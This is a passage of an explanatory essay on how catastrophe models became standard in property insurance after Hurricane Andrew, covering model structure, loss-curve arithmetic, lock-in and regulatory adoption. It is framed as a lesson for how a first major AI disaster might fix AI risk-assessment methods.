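# How a first major disaster fixes a field's risk methods, from Hurricane Andrew to AI

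## What a catastrophe model calculates

A catastrophe model is a computer program that simulates many possible disasters and estimates what each would cost an insurer. Property insurers use these programs to set prices and to decide how much reinsurance to buy, which is insurance against their own large losses. Specialist firms began selling the models in the late 1980s, but most potential buyers were sceptical. In August 1992 Hurricane Andrew struck Florida and cost insurers far more than their own methods had allowed for, and within a few years the models were standard in the industry. Rating agencies, price regulators and the officials who write capital rules have since built them into their procedures.

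Hurricane Andrew settled how the insurance industry measures risk. Companies and governments are trying out several ways of assessing the dangers of advanced AI, and none is generally accepted. A first major AI catastrophe (the first event caused or made possible by AI that kills at least dozens of people or does billions of dollars of damage) might fix one of these methods in place, whatever its merits. How likely that is depends partly on how the insurance models took hold, and that history is hard to follow without knowing what the models calculate and how much their results depend on judgment.

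### Why past claims are a poor guide

A car insurer can price next year's policies from past claims, because accidents happen in large numbers every year and the totals change slowly. The association of US state insurance regulators (NAIC, 2024) uses car insurance as a comparison in a draft primer for its members. The method requires plentiful data and a past that resembles the future, and hurricanes meet neither condition. *Uncertainty in Hurricane Risk Modeling and Implications for Securitization* (Miller, 1999) reports about 210 hurricane landfalls in the eastern United States over a hundred years. Miller estimates that only about 14 of them passed close enough to any given point on the coast to damage it. Meanwhile, people moved to the coast, builders used new materials and states rewrote their building codes, so the losses from a 1926 storm are a poor guide to what the same storm would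 cost today.

Insurers knew this and used rough methods. One rule of thumb, according to The Actuary's *Insights* (2025), was to double the largest loss on record. Before Andrew that gave about $8 billion, roughly half of what Andrew cost. Other insurers averaged their claims over a period of years, but NAIC's *Catastrophe Models Property* points out that even a 20-year average can misrepresent the risk. An insurer that averages over quiet decades will charge too little, and one whose period includes a great hurricane may charge too much.

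### From a storm to a claim

Most catastrophe models have three parts, which run in sequence. The **hazard** module holds a catalogue of simulated events, each with a location, a strength, a path and a yearly probability. Hurricane modellers use the historical record to generate a far larger set of storms that could plausibly occur. *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida* (Heitfield, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, reports that every approved Florida model draws on the same government database of Atlantic storm tracks, which goes back to the 1850s. The module then calculates each simulated storm's wind speed at every insured address, taking account of local terrain.

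Physics helps a good deal at this stage because equations of motion limit what a hurricane can do. According to The Actuary, modellers of terrorism, liability lawsuits or the spread of disease have much less to constrain their models, because those events depend on how people think and behave. Harm from AI presumably belongs in this group, at least where it involves misuse.

The **vulnerability** module estimates the damage at each address from the wind speed there, using damage functions, which are equations that give the expected share of a building's value lost at a given wind speed. Timber houses need different functions from concrete ones, and roof straps, storm shutters and the year of construction also affect the damage, so one model can contain tens of thousands of functions. Modellers also estimate how widely losses could vary around each expected value, because two identical houses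 in the same wind can suffer different amounts of damage. For example, a tile from a neighbour's roof may break a window in one of them and let the storm inside.

The **financial** module receives the damage in dollars and applies the terms of the insurance. Suppose a storm does $120,000 of damage to a house whose owner bears the first $8,000; the insurer then owes $112,000, unless the policy has a lower limit. The module adds up such sums over every property the insurer covers and subtracts whatever its reinsurers would pay. Some modellers also raise the total to reflect the higher price of labour and materials after a large disaster. What comes out is a list in which each simulated storm has a yearly chance and a loss. (NAIC counts the insurer's record of its properties and policy terms as a fourth, "exposure" module, but the calculation is the same.)

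### Four storms

All the headline figures come from arithmetic on that list. A commercial catalogue has thousands of events, but four are enough to show the method. An insurer might face a storm that would cost it $1 billion and has a 10% chance of striking in any year, a $5 billion storm with a 4% chance, a $15 billion storm with a 1% chance and a $40 billion storm with a 0.4% chance.

| Loss from the storm | Chance in any year | Loss × chance | Chance of a loss at least this large |
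|---|---|---|---|
| $40bn | 0.4% | $0.16bn | 0.4% |
| $15bn | 1% | $0.15bn | 1.4% |
| $5bn | 4% | $0.20bn | 5.4% |
| $1bn | 10% | $0.10bn | 15.4% |

The last column is the exceedance probability curve, which gives, for each size of loss, the yearly chance of a loss at least that large. Each value is the sum of the yearly chances of all storms that cause at least that loss. Only the largest storm causes a loss of $40 billion, so the chance of a loss that large is 0.4%. The two largest storms each cause a loss of at least $15 billion, and their chances add up to 1.4%.

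Simple addition slightly overstates the chances, because it counts a year with two storms twice. Miller gives the exact version, on the usual assumption that storms arrive independently of one another:

EP(l) = 1 − exp[−λ(1 − F(l))]

Here λ is the average number of storms a year and F(l) is the chance that any one storm costs less than l. In the example, λ is 0.154 and one storm in eleven costs $15 billion or more. The exact annual chance of a loss that large is therefore 1.39%, compared with 1.4% in the table. The gap is wider at $1 billion, 14.3% compared with 15.4%, but it is negligible for the rare losses that matter here.

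The average annual loss is the total modelled loss divided by the number of simulated years. In 1,000 simulated years the insurer would expect a hundred $1 billion storms, forty of $5 billion, ten of $15 billion and four of $40 billion. Those add up to $610 billion, or $0.61 billion a year, which is also the sum of the third column. The insurer has to collect at least this much in premiums each year, on average, to pay its catastrophe claims.

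The 1-in-100-year loss is the loss that an insurer has a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding in any one year. As you read down the table, the running total passes 1% at the $15 billion storm, so that is the 1-in-100-year loss. Insurers often call this figure the probable maximum loss, which is misleading because the catalogue contains a storm that causes nearly three times that loss. The term "1-in-100-year" is also misleading, because it describes a yearly chance, not a timetable. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one such loss is about 26%.

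The example also shows why averages of past claims can mislead. The $15 billion and $40 billion storms account for half of the average annual loss, yet about three in four 20-year periods would contain neither. An insurer that averaged its claims over a period without either storm would estimate its annual loss at around $0.30 billion, half the true figure. If the period had included one $15 billion storm, the estimate would be about $1.05 billion.

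### What happens when one number changes

If the modellers re-examine the evidence and lower the yearly chance of the $15 billion storm from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of losing at least $15 billion in a year drops from 1.4% to 0.9%. Because that is below 1%, the next smaller storm now sets the 1-in-100-year loss, which falls from $15 billion to $5 billion. The average annual loss falls much less, from $0.61 billion to about $0.54 billion.

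The 1-in-100-year loss helps to determine an insurer's capital requirement, the money that a regulator or rating agency expects it to hold against bad years. The NAIC's capital formula, for example, uses modelled 1-in-100-year losses for hurricanes and earthquakes as an input. If a regulator required the insurer in the example to hold capital equal to its 1-in-100-year loss, the revision would lower the requirement by $10 billion.

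Even a century of perfect records would not be enough to tell whether the storm's annual chance is 1% or 0.5%. The probability of seeing no such storm in a hundred years is 37% if the annual chance is 1% and 61% if it is 0.5%, so its absence would be unsurprising in either case. Seeing it exactly once is only a little more likely at 1% than at 0.5%.

The four-storm catalogue does exaggerate the jump. With thousands of events, the curve is smooth, and changing one storm would barely affect it. But modellers usually revise their estimates of how often whole classes of severe storm occur, rather than a single storm, and those estimates are highly uncertain. To measure part of this uncertainty, Miller tested how much a model's results might have differed if a different set of 210 hurricanes had occurred. Miller fitted a curve to the losses from a commercial model, drew 500 artificial records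 of 210 storms each from that curve, and refitted it to each record. For losses rarer than about 1 in 80 years, 90% of the results lay between roughly 0.5 and 2.5 times the original estimate.

Almost all of that spread came from uncertainty about the size of the losses from the worst few hurricanes. The number of hurricanes is much better known, because the record gives an average of 2.07 landfalls a year with a standard error of only 0.16. More data will reduce the uncertainty about losses only slowly, since halving it would take four times as many years of records.

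Miller's range covers only the error due to the shortness of the record. *Managing Catastrophe Model Uncertainty, Issues and Challenges* (2011), a later paper from Guy Carpenter, the reinsurance broker where Miller worked, also allows for other sources of error, such as a wrongly chosen formula, omitted causes of loss and approximations in the computing. For an insurer with business across the whole country, it concludes that a modelled 100-year loss of $1,117,243,572 means about a billion dollars, and perhaps half a billion or two and a half billion. For an insurer that operates only in Florida, which has had about 30% of the recorded major landfalls, Guy Carpenter calculates that the part of the range due to limited data is 1.8 times as wide.

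Within a range like that, the modeller's judgment determines where the published figure falls. Heitfield compared the seven models that Florida had approved for use in 2021. Their makers had substantially the same storm data, and a state commission had examined all seven. Their estimates still differed considerably for individual ZIP codes, so much that the lowest estimates for the riskiest quarter of ZIP codes were similar to the average estimates for the next quarter down. Heitfield attributes most of the differences to the makers' choices, such as whether to give less weight to old storms because the climate has changed. Experts can reasonably disagree about such choices, but no one can test them within a working lifetime, and they can determine how much capital an insurer must hold.

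The choice of summary figure also matters, because the 1-in-100-year loss does not reflect the size of rarer losses. If the worst storm in the example cost $80 billion instead of $40 billion, the 1-in-100-year loss would still be $15 billion, since it depends only on where the curve crosses 1%. Karen Clark, who founded the modelling firm AIR and spent two decades promoting these curves, wrote in Carrier Management (2015) that the probable maximum losses taken from them give "only a partial picture" of what a company could lose.

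### Lock-in

People in the industry may go on using a figure whose weaknesses they know because of lock-in, the state in which a method stays in use because so much depends on it, even when better ones exist. The term's modern use comes from the economist Arthur (1989), whose paper *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* is about technologies that improve as more people adopt them. For example, technology A might be worth 10 to its first user and gain 1 for every ten users who join, while technology B is worth only 4 at the start but gains 3 for every ten. Each newcomer picks A because it is worth more at the time. After ninety adoptions, A is worth 19 to the next user. B would have been worth 31 had everyone chosen it, but nobody gains by switching first because B is still worth only 4 to that person.

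Railway gauge is the standard historical case. Puffert recounts in *Path Dependence* that the engineer George Stephenson took the width of 4 feet 8½ inches from the coal tramways he had worked on near Newcastle. Most engineers since have preferred a broader gauge, but Stephenson's spread because new lines had to connect with their neighbours, and it has outlasted all the equipment originally built for it.

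Puffert lists three general conditions for this sort of persistence: parts that have to fit together, benefits that grow with common use, and investments that are hard to undo, including training. Insurance has counterparts to all three. An insurer, its broker and its reinsurers can negotiate more easily if they all use the same kind of loss curve, so the curve becomes a shared standard. Staff spend years learning one firm's software. Contracts also come to depend on a model's output. Miller describes a bond that passed part of the insurer USAA's hurricane risk to investors, covering 80% of $500 million of losses above the first $1 billion. The agency that rated the bond relied on AIR's model for the annual chance that investors would lose any money (1.35%) and the annual chance that they would lose all of it (0.55%). Rules that name a method make it harder still to change, as in Florida,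 which requires insurers to support their rates with approved hurricane models.

None of this proves that a method is bad. A method can also last because it is the best one available, and from the outside the two cases look alike. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis, the best-known sceptics on this point, distinguish three situations. An early choice may persist and do no harm. It may turn out badly, though nobody could have known at the time and changing course now would cost more than it is worth. Or people may have failed to take a better option that was both known and within reach. Liebowitz and Margolis consider only the third a real failure, and they doubt that it happens often. Their main evidence is the QWERTY keyboard, whose supposedly far superior rival was at most 2 to 6 percent better in the studies they trust.

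Their test is useful for catastrophe models, though the answer may differ from one part of the method to another. Simulating storms has clear advantages over averaging old claims. In *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, a working party of insurers, model vendors and Oxford researchers credits the models with letting a company compare very different kinds of risk on one scale and with making cover cheaper. Insurers would probably choose simulation again if they were starting today. It is less clear that they would again rely so heavily on the 1-in-100-year loss, since the same simulations yield measures that do take account of the $40 billion storm. A model can also look accurate partly because people act on it, an effect sociologists call performativity, so a good match between the model and the market does not settle the question.

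## Before and during Andrew: models that few insurers trusted, 1986 to 1992

Don Friedman, a researcher at the Travelers Insurance Company in Connecticut, began simulating natural disasters by computer in the 1960s, more than twenty years before most insurers wanted the method. *Foundation and Development of Natural Catastrophe Modeling*, a history that draws on his recollections and those of other early modellers, calls him "arguably the chief pioneer" of the field.

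Friedman's *Insurance and the Natural Hazards* (1972) explained why insurers could not estimate future risk from past damage. A severe storm over farmland and a moderate one over a city can cause the same total damage, so insurers cannot infer from damage totals how often severe storms occur. His example was Hurricane Betsy in 1965. Other Gulf Coast storms had been as severe, but Betsy struck New Orleans and did nearly $1.5 billion of damage, more than any earlier natural disaster in the United States. The damage would have been far less if the storm had passed a few tens of miles to either side.

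Friedman therefore simulated the storms, the buildings and the damage separately, as modellers still do. His program divided the mainland United States into 90,000 cells of about 30 square miles and ran artificial storms and earthquakes across them on an IBM mainframe. By 1972 he had loaded housing data for the Gulf and South Atlantic states and for California. The program could produce any number of 25-year sequences of "synthetic loss experience", in which a great disaster occurred whenever a severe storm hit a large town.

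Travelers used Friedman's hurricane model for its own projections, according to Insurance Journal's *From Pin Maps to the World Wide Web* (2001). Few other insurers took up such models, and the industry was slow to see how computers could help it assess catastrophe risk. Insurers dismissed the Alaskan earthquake of 1964 and Hurricane Camille in 1969 as random events that had struck thinly populated places.

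### Karen Clark's storms

In the early 1980s Karen Clark worked in a small research group at the Boston office of Commercial Union, a British-owned insurer. The company capped the amount of coastal property its salespeople could insure, and when they reached the cap they asked where it came from. Clark told her old university, Boston University (2010), that it came from "some people sitting around in a room". Her task was to find a better way to set it. She told Carrier Management that the company later closed the research group and moved her to an actuarial department, but she kept working on the hurricane model in the evenings and at weekends.

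Clark (1986) set out the result in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management*. She started from the 113 hurricanes that made landfall in the United States between 1900 and 1985. (Miller's later figure of about 210 landfalls in a century presumably uses a wider definition.) For each simulated year, the program first draws a number of hurricanes from a curve Clark fitted to the yearly counts. Of the 86 years, 26 had no landfalls, 29 had one, and a single year had six.

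The program then picks a landing point for each storm between Texas and Maine. Several stretches of coast had no hurricane on record, but Clark doubted that their true chance was zero, so she averaged the hurricane counts over neighbouring stretches. The program next picks values for four features that determine how destructive the storm is: the air pressure at its centre, the distance from the centre to the strongest winds, its forward speed, and the angle at which it crosses the coast. It uses these to calculate the wind in every affected ZIP code, then uses the wind to calculate the damage to property there.

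Clark drew the features of each simulated storm from smooth curves that she had fitted to the records. Writers often describe this as recombining the features of past storms, as Gray (2021) does in *Hazardous simulations*, which is nearly right. But a fitted curve extends past the last data point, so it can produce a storm stronger than any on record, which reusing recorded values cannot do. How far the curve should extend is partly a matter of opinion. Meteorologists set upper and lower limits for Clark, "somewhat subjectively" in her words, and the program drew again whenever a value fell outside them. The curves were also based on few storms. To estimate how strong hurricanes could be on each 100-nautical-mile stretch, Clark pooled the records from 400 miles of coast, and even then one stretch had only seven storms and none had more than 31.

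Clark used the program to simulate 2,000 years, or about 2,600 hurricanes at the historical rate. For a hypothetical insurer with $7.2 billion of insured property, the average annual loss was $9 million and the 1-in-100-year loss was $118 million, thirteen times the average. An insurer could also enter a different spread of property, such as fewer houses on the Louisiana coast, and see how both figures changed.

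Clark claimed less for her model than some of her later customers did. She wrote that its output is a long-run distribution of losses and that "there are no actual data to compare" with it. Modellers could check whether the simulated storms resembled real ones, but they could seldom check the damage equations against claims from real storms, because insurers seldom kept good enough records. The model was meant to estimate long-run costs, and a single storm involves too much chance for anyone to expect the model to match its losses exactly. Clark argued for using it anyway because insurers were making decisions about catastrophes every day and had no better way to estimate the odds.

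Clark also described her work as more different from Friedman's than his 1972 paper suggests. In the Boston University interview, she said that analysts at Travelers could predict the damage from one storm but did not consider how likely that storm was. Friedman's paper, though, describes simulated sequences of years in which storms arrive at random times and places. He was still testing the program then, so Clark may have been describing how Travelers used it in practice. In the 1980s, any insurer could buy such a model, which was clearly new.

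### Thirty clients

Clark's paper led a large insurance broker to offer her a job. She proposed instead to start her own firm with the broker as a client, and in 1987 she founded Applied Insurance Research (AIR) in Boston. At about the same time, Hemant Shah, a Stanford business graduate, and Weimin Dong, a doctoral student in engineering there, founded Risk Management Solutions (RMS). Their product was based on the earthquake research of Shah's father, a Stanford professor. AIR concentrated on hurricanes and RMS on earthquakes.

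Computing was slow and expensive. Clark's first computer, bought in 1989, cost $60,000 and had one gigabyte of storage. Finding buyers was harder. *In Nature's Casino* (Lewis, 2007), a magazine article, describes a talk that Clark gave to underwriters at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, soon after her paper came out. Her model estimated that one storm could cause more than $30 billion in insured losses, but her listeners assumed that the worst catastrophe would cost a few billion. She spoke for 45 minutes and nobody asked a question. By 1992 AIR had about 30 clients, most of them reinsurers in London.

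Underwriters at Lloyd's already had methods that had worked well for them. Reinsurers commonly went by market share, according to a former AIR employee in Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022). They compared an insurer's premiums with the whole industry's and assumed that it would bear a similar share of the losses. For example, an insurer with 5% of the premiums would expect to pay $350 million if a storm caused $7 billion in insured losses. The calculation is quick, but it takes the storm's total losses as given and treats premiums as a measure of the property at risk. In coastal Florida, property values had been growing faster than premiums.

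Other insurers adjusted the losses from past storms for growth, or took an arbitrary percentage of the value they insured in an area. Few had the data to do much better. An underwriter who worked in reinsurance in 1992 told Business Insurance that insurers reported the property they covered by state, and that figures for each county would have seemed "crazy granular".

Hurricane Hugo should have cast doubt on the old methods. It struck South Carolina in September 1989 as a Category 4 storm, the second-highest grade on the five-point scale, and cost insurers about $4 billion, far more than any earlier hurricane. Its strongest winds came ashore well north of Charleston, around the small town of McClellanville, as Clark pointed out in PropertyCasualty360's *Are insurers prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016). Many in the industry still took the loss as what a great hurricane would cost if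 it hit a city. Clark recalls that the industry settled on $7 billion as the most that any hurricane could cost it. The number may have come from an industry study, the Insurance Research Council's *Catastrophic Losses* (1986), which traced how insurers would pay for two hypothetical hurricanes of $7 billion each. The rule of doubling the largest past loss gave nearly the same answer. Hugo had cost little more than half the supposed maximum, so the old methods seemed to leave some margin.

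### The estimate and the bill

Andrew came ashore near Homestead, about 20 miles south of downtown Miami, at around five in the morning on 24 August 1992. It killed 26 people directly, destroyed about 25,000 homes and damaged another 100,000.

Accounts differ on when AIR published its estimate. In the Boston University profile, Clark gave it while the storm was still approaching Florida, which would make it a forecast. Churney and Ma (2012), both of AIR, instead put it "within hours of Hurricane Andrew's landfall". Clark agrees in a first-person piece, *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today*, where she writes that the storm had just landed and that she took a few hours to find the courage to release the figure. Lewis describes her working at nine that morning from the storm's path and intensity. So Clark already knew where Andrew had struck and how strong it was, and the model did not have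 to predict either.

The estimate, sent by fax, was that insured losses could reach $13 billion. Clients phoned at once to object. One bet Clark five pounds that the total would stay under $6 billion, she told Insurance Journal in *'The Phones Started Ringing Right Away'* (2022). Somebody at Lloyd's asked how much "a few mobile homes and an Air Force base" could cost. Another person there reasoned that Andrew had to be cheaper than Hugo, because Hugo had hit Charleston and Andrew had missed Miami. Clark recalls that she and her colleagues "were not 100% confident" themselves.

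Insurers took months to grasp the size of the loss, partly because they learn what a storm has cost them only as claims arrive. Three weeks after landfall, The Christian Science Monitor's *Hurricane Iniki Adds to Burden Of US Insurers* (1992) still put the insured loss at $7.8 billion. Nine days later, Prudential raised its estimate of its own losses to more than $1 billion, four times its earlier figure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prudential Boosts Andrew Damage Estimate* (1992). Prudential explained that hurricanes had generally destroyed at most 30% to 40% of a damaged property's value, but Andrew was averaging 50%. The industry's final count was $15.5 billion.

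Andrew drove 11 insurers into insolvency, according to most accounts, including AIR's. Lecomte and Gahagan (1998), in *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida*, count nine, plus a tenth that failed because it had to contribute to the others' unpaid claims. The Insurance Information Institute counts at least 16, but that covers all of 1992 and 1993, according to Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026). On any count, most were small companies. Eight of Lecomte and Gahagan's nine were Florida firms, none with more than $4.4 million in surplus, the money an insurer holds beyond what it owes. Six of the nine were founded in the mid-1980s, so they had never been through a major hurricane in Florida, where the last one had struck 17 years before Andrew.

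The failed insurers left more than $400 million in unpaid claims, and the state fund that covers such claims could raise only about $70 million a year from the surviving insurers. Florida had to double the levy and borrow the rest. According to AIR, Andrew also badly weakened some 30 companies that did not fail.

### What one storm could prove

Clark has said that Andrew "clearly demonstrated the credibility of the modeling approach". That is fair for one part of the approach, estimating damage from a storm's track and strength, which AIR's program did far better than the rules of thumb. Even so, the top of AIR's range was about 16% too low. Lewis reports that Clark had warned that losses would be higher if builders had ignored the building codes, and investigators later found that many had. A shortage of materials and labour also made repairs more expensive.

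This half of the model is still far from exact, even though modellers now have many more claims to learn from. In 2007 Lewis asked what the Miami hurricane of 1926 would cost if it struck again. For the same storm, AIR estimated $80 billion, RMS $106 billion and a third firm, Eqecat, $63 billion.

Clark says AIR beat the rules of thumb because it used the value of the actual property in the storm's path, while insurers used premiums. That advantage did not depend on simulating thousands of storms. A company with good property data and sound damage equations could have modeled that one storm and come out near $13 billion, and some insurers had begun to test their portfolios against a few chosen storms in the 1980s. Simple arithmetic would also have helped. In *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (1992), published three months after the storm, Clark noted that Hugo and Andrew had nearly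 identical top winds and that the Miami area had almost four times the population of Charleston's. Four times Hugo's $4 billion is $16 billion. That figure is close partly by luck, since neither storm hit its city squarely, but it is a better guess than any the Lloyd's underwriters offered.

The other half of the model estimates how often such storms come, and Andrew barely tested it. Even if AIR's catalogue had been wrong about the frequency of storms like Andrew by a factor of ten, the fax would still have put the loss at up to $13 billion, because the calculation that morning didn't use the storm's probability.

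Insurers did learn something about frequency from the fact that the storm had happened at all, but not much. Suppose one underwriter believes that a loss as large as Andrew's has a 1% chance in any year and a colleague believes it is 0.5%. The chance of at least one such loss in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the yearly chance. Over a thirty-year career that gives:

| Yearly chance of such a loss | Chance of at least one in 30 years |
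|---|---|
| 2% | 45% |
| 1% | 26% |
| 0.5% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

One such loss is 26/14, or about 1.9, times as likely under the first underwriter's 1% as under the second's 0.5%. Someone who began with no preference should end up about 65% confident in the first view, and someone who had thought the second view twice as likely should end up undecided. The same storm supports 2% over 1% by a similar margin, so it gives no particular support to whichever figure a vendor has chosen. Yet in the four-storm example, halving one storm's probability cut the 1-in-100-year loss by two-thirds.

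One event can be much stronger evidence against a claim that something cannot happen. The table shows that Andrew counts by almost nine to one against an underwriter who thought such a loss had a 0.1% yearly chance, and it refutes the belief that a hurricane could cost at most $7 billion. Insurers were therefore right to abandon that ceiling. But its failure did not show that AIR's curve was right, because it was equally consistent with any curve that allowed for a loss of $15 billion.

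In an article in November 1992, Clark argued that Andrew "was not a rare event" and that insurers should expect multi-billion-dollar hurricane losses every few years. She relied on the long record of landfalls and the growth of the coastal population, which were better evidence about the frequency of such losses than Andrew itself. She had set out both in 1986, and her argument had hardly changed, but Andrew had given insurers a reason to listen.

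Insurers had watched two methods give different answers to the same question on the same morning, and over the following months the claims had shown which was closer. Very few questions about rare disasters get settled so publicly. According to Lewis, nobody rang Clark to congratulate her, but many people rang to ask for the model. Those who bought it also got the barely tested probabilities behind its average annual loss and 1-in-100-year loss. Andrew also raised confidence in models it had not tested at all. RMS had begun with earthquakes, yet one of its executives said in Business Insurance's *Hurricane Andrew impacted how industry models catastrophe risks* that catastrophe models had been "almost an academic exercise" before the storm and were "a must-have" afterwards.

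Insurers could still have good reason to buy the models. An insurer has to assume some storm frequency, if only implicitly, and an estimate based on 86 years of storms is better than one that a few people agree on. Clark made this argument in 1986, and it was as sound then as it was after Andrew, but hardly anyone acted on it. Some observers continued to consider the models untested for years. In 1998, when rating agencies and regulators were already asking for modelled losses, Lecomte and Gahagan still called the models "unproven" and expected the next major hurricanes to test their credibility. Like Andrew, those storms would mostly test the damage estimates.

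## How the models became required, 1992 to 2026

In the autumn of 1992 an insurer could ignore catastrophe models without penalty. By 2017 most American insurers with a lot of property in areas prone to hurricanes or earthquakes could not calculate their minimum capital without one. Nobody planned this change. Reinsurers, rating agencies, state officials and investors adopted the models to solve their own problems, and each adoption made the models harder for someone else to avoid.

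### Reinsurers and rating agencies

Reinsurers acted first. Many of the insurers that Andrew ruined had bought too little reinsurance, and according to Gray, reinsurers were reluctant to sell much more of it in Florida after the storm. They needed a better way to judge the risks they were taking on.

Suppose a reinsurer is asked to cover the part of an insurer's hurricane losses next year that falls between $100 million and $200 million. To set a price, it needs to know how likely the losses are to reach $100 million and to pass $200 million. An exceedance probability curve gives both probabilities, which the common method before Andrew, comparing market shares, did not. If they are 4% and 1%, the reinsurer can expect to pay an average of between $1 million and $4 million a year, and it can add its margin to that. Gray credits the modelled probable maximum loss with helping to bring reinsurers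 back to the Gulf and Atlantic coasts, because insurers, reinsurers and regulators could now base their arguments on the same curve.

The rating agency A.M. Best, which grades insurers on their ability to pay claims, had to compare companies whose exposure to disasters varied widely. *What Constrains Insolvency in Property Insurance* (Wu, 2025) estimates that customers are more willing to buy from a highly rated insurer. By 1998 rating agencies were asking insurers for modelled losses.

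Mosher (2009), in *Cat Risk and Data Quality in the Rating Process*, described A.M. Best's calculation. The agency started with an insurer's surplus and subtracted the largest of three amounts: the modelled 1-in-100-year wind loss, the modelled 1-in-250-year earthquake loss, and any recent large loss. It used a rarer event for earthquakes, presumably because damaging ones happen less often. If an insurer's only serious earthquake risk is one with a 0.6% yearly chance, its 1-in-100-year earthquake loss is zero, but its 1-in-250-year loss is the full cost of that earthquake.

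For example, an insurer might have $500 million of surplus, a 1-in-100-year wind loss of $100 million after reinsurance, and little exposure to earthquakes. After tax relief at the 35% rate of the time, the storm would cost it $65 million, so A.M. Best would judge it as if it had $435 million of surplus. A separate stress test assumed that a second disaster struck before the company had recovered. A.M. Best added 80% of the first loss to the company's unpaid claims, allowed for the extra money reinsurers would owe it, and subtracted another $65 million, which left $370 million. For most companies, A.M. Best would tolerate a fall of 15 points in the resulting score, about one grade. It allowed up to 30 points for companies that managed catastrophe risk well and could easily raise money.

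A.M. Best had doubts about the models even as it came to depend on them. After the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, it warned that they were "only tools" and that insurers could not manage their largest exposures with them alone, Insurance Journal reported. The same announcement tightened the requirement by making insurers select certain options when they ran their models from 2006 on. Attanasio (2012), in *Catastrophe Analysis in A.M. Best Ratings*, wrote that the agency did not insist on a particular vendor or on more than one model, but expected managers to explain why they relied on the model they used and to compare its estimates with their five worst actual losses.

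An insurer could protect its grade by covering fewer houses near the coast or by buying more reinsurance. Reinsurance is expensive, and insurers wanted to recover the cost from homeowners. Florida regulates home insurance prices, so insurers began to include modelled losses in their requests to charge more.

### Florida's commission

Rollins (2008) recalls in *The Changing Regulatory Environment for Catastrophe Models* that political leaders' first impulse was to ban the models from price filings. Rollins was a vice-president of AIR and had an interest in the matter, but the account fits the politics of the time. Homeowners faced steep price increases based on calculations that nobody outside the vendors could check.

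A ban was also risky because mortgage lenders required windstorm cover. Gray quotes newspaper reports from 1993 in which residents, bankers and builders feared that the coastal property market would collapse without it. The state needed private insurers, but they would not stay at the old prices. In 1995 the legislature therefore created a panel of experts, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, to decide which methods insurers could use. The commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) describes its work since then.

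The Commission has 12 seats, for the state's insurance consumer advocate, managers of the state's own insurance bodies, an emergency-management official, several actuaries, a structural engineer, and university experts in meteorology, statistics, computing and insurance finance. In November 2025, five seats were vacant, including the meteorologist's and the statistician's. The Commission also has a "Professional Team" of 11 outside specialists, who do much of the detailed checking.

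The Commission revises its standards every odd-numbered year, and the 2025 edition has 38, covering the historical storms a model starts from, its damage functions, its statistics and its software. In outline, a review begins when a modelling firm sends in a written submission with a long set of standard forms, including projected losses by ZIP code and comparisons with claims from real hurricanes. The Commission lists the gaps and the firm fills them. The Professional Team then visits the firm and examines the parts of the model that the firm keeps secret from competitors. Finally, the firm presents the model to the Commission, whose members discuss trade secrets in a closed session and vote one by one in public. Acceptance is temporary. The Commission (2025) confirmed in a letter to Verisk, which now owns AIR, that its approval would expire on 1 November 2027.

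Under the law that created the Commission, *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* in the Florida Statutes (2025), an insurer must use accepted methods in its price filings and "may not modify or adjust" them. The state's hurricane reinsurance fund must also use them where feasible. The legislature allowed the Commission to approve any actuarial method, but the Commission has reviewed only computer simulations because it considers no other approach widely accepted. In 1996 it accepted only AIR's model, and models from AIR and its successor have passed every review since.

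By law, the Commission judges whether models are "accurate or reliable", but it certifies less than those words suggest. It defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards, and it adds that accuracy cannot mean matching known facts exactly. That is reasonable, since no one can observe the true yearly chance of a great hurricane. But it also means that models with quite different estimates can all count as accurate, as the seven that Florida had approved for 2021 did.

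An insurer can choose among the accepted models but may not alter them. Heitfield compared premiums across Florida ZIP codes and found that premiums were higher where the accepted models disagreed more, after allowing for expected losses, house prices and the local population. If the disagreement in 2021 had been a tenth smaller, a typical homeowner would have paid $50 to $90 less a year. Heitfield suggests that insurers may charge extra when they are unsure of the risk, or may support a price increase with whichever accepted model gives the highest losses.

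Officials can compare an insurer's model with their own, which lets them question a filing without depending on a vendor. Researchers at Florida International University built this public model for the state, and regulators have used it since 2005. A separate law, *Fla. Stat. 627.06281*, required its developers to submit it to the Commission by March 2007, and it has passed each review since. The Professional Team spent three days on it in May 2025, according to the Commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025). The public model is a weaker check on how often great storms occur, because its developers use the same record of past hurricanes as the commercial firms.

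The state gradually used modelled losses for more purposes. Another provision, *Fla. Stat. 627.062*, stops regulators from rejecting a price as excessive merely because the insurer bought reinsurance up to its estimated 250-year loss, so a modelled figure now helps determine how much insurers can charge homeowners. In 2009 the Commission added probable maximum losses to its remit, which had covered only prices. It added flood models after 2014. Since 2022 it has also helped choose the hurricanes for the state's yearly stress tests of insurers.

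Other states came to rely on Florida's reviews. In 2007 Louisiana's regulator announced that it would accept only models the Florida Commission had accepted, according to Rollins. By 2008 AIR was answering regulators' questions in more than a dozen states. Rollins complained that Florida regulators still resisted models the Commission had accepted, and that fixed standards might discourage vendors from submitting new methods. The second complaint is more serious, because a firm with a better but unfamiliar method must first persuade a panel whose standards describe the existing method.

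### Investors and foreign regulators

Catastrophe bonds spread the use of the models beyond the insurance industry. Investors in these bonds lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. They cannot inspect the insured houses, so they need someone else to estimate the chance of a loss. AIR's model provided that estimate for the USAA bond described earlier, which was sold in 1997. By the time of the 2004 hurricanes, insurers were using such bonds alongside ordinary reinsurance.

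Bermuda and the European Union built modelled losses into their capital rules. Investors had founded several new reinsurers in Bermuda soon after Andrew, when cover was scarce and expensive. Since 2008, Bermuda's regulator has based its capital charge for catastrophes for the largest companies on the average loss in the worst 1% of modelled years. The European Union's Solvency II rules, in force since 2016, set capital at the loss that an insurer has a 0.5% chance of exceeding in a year, across all its risks. Insurers may calculate this amount with their own models if their supervisor agrees.

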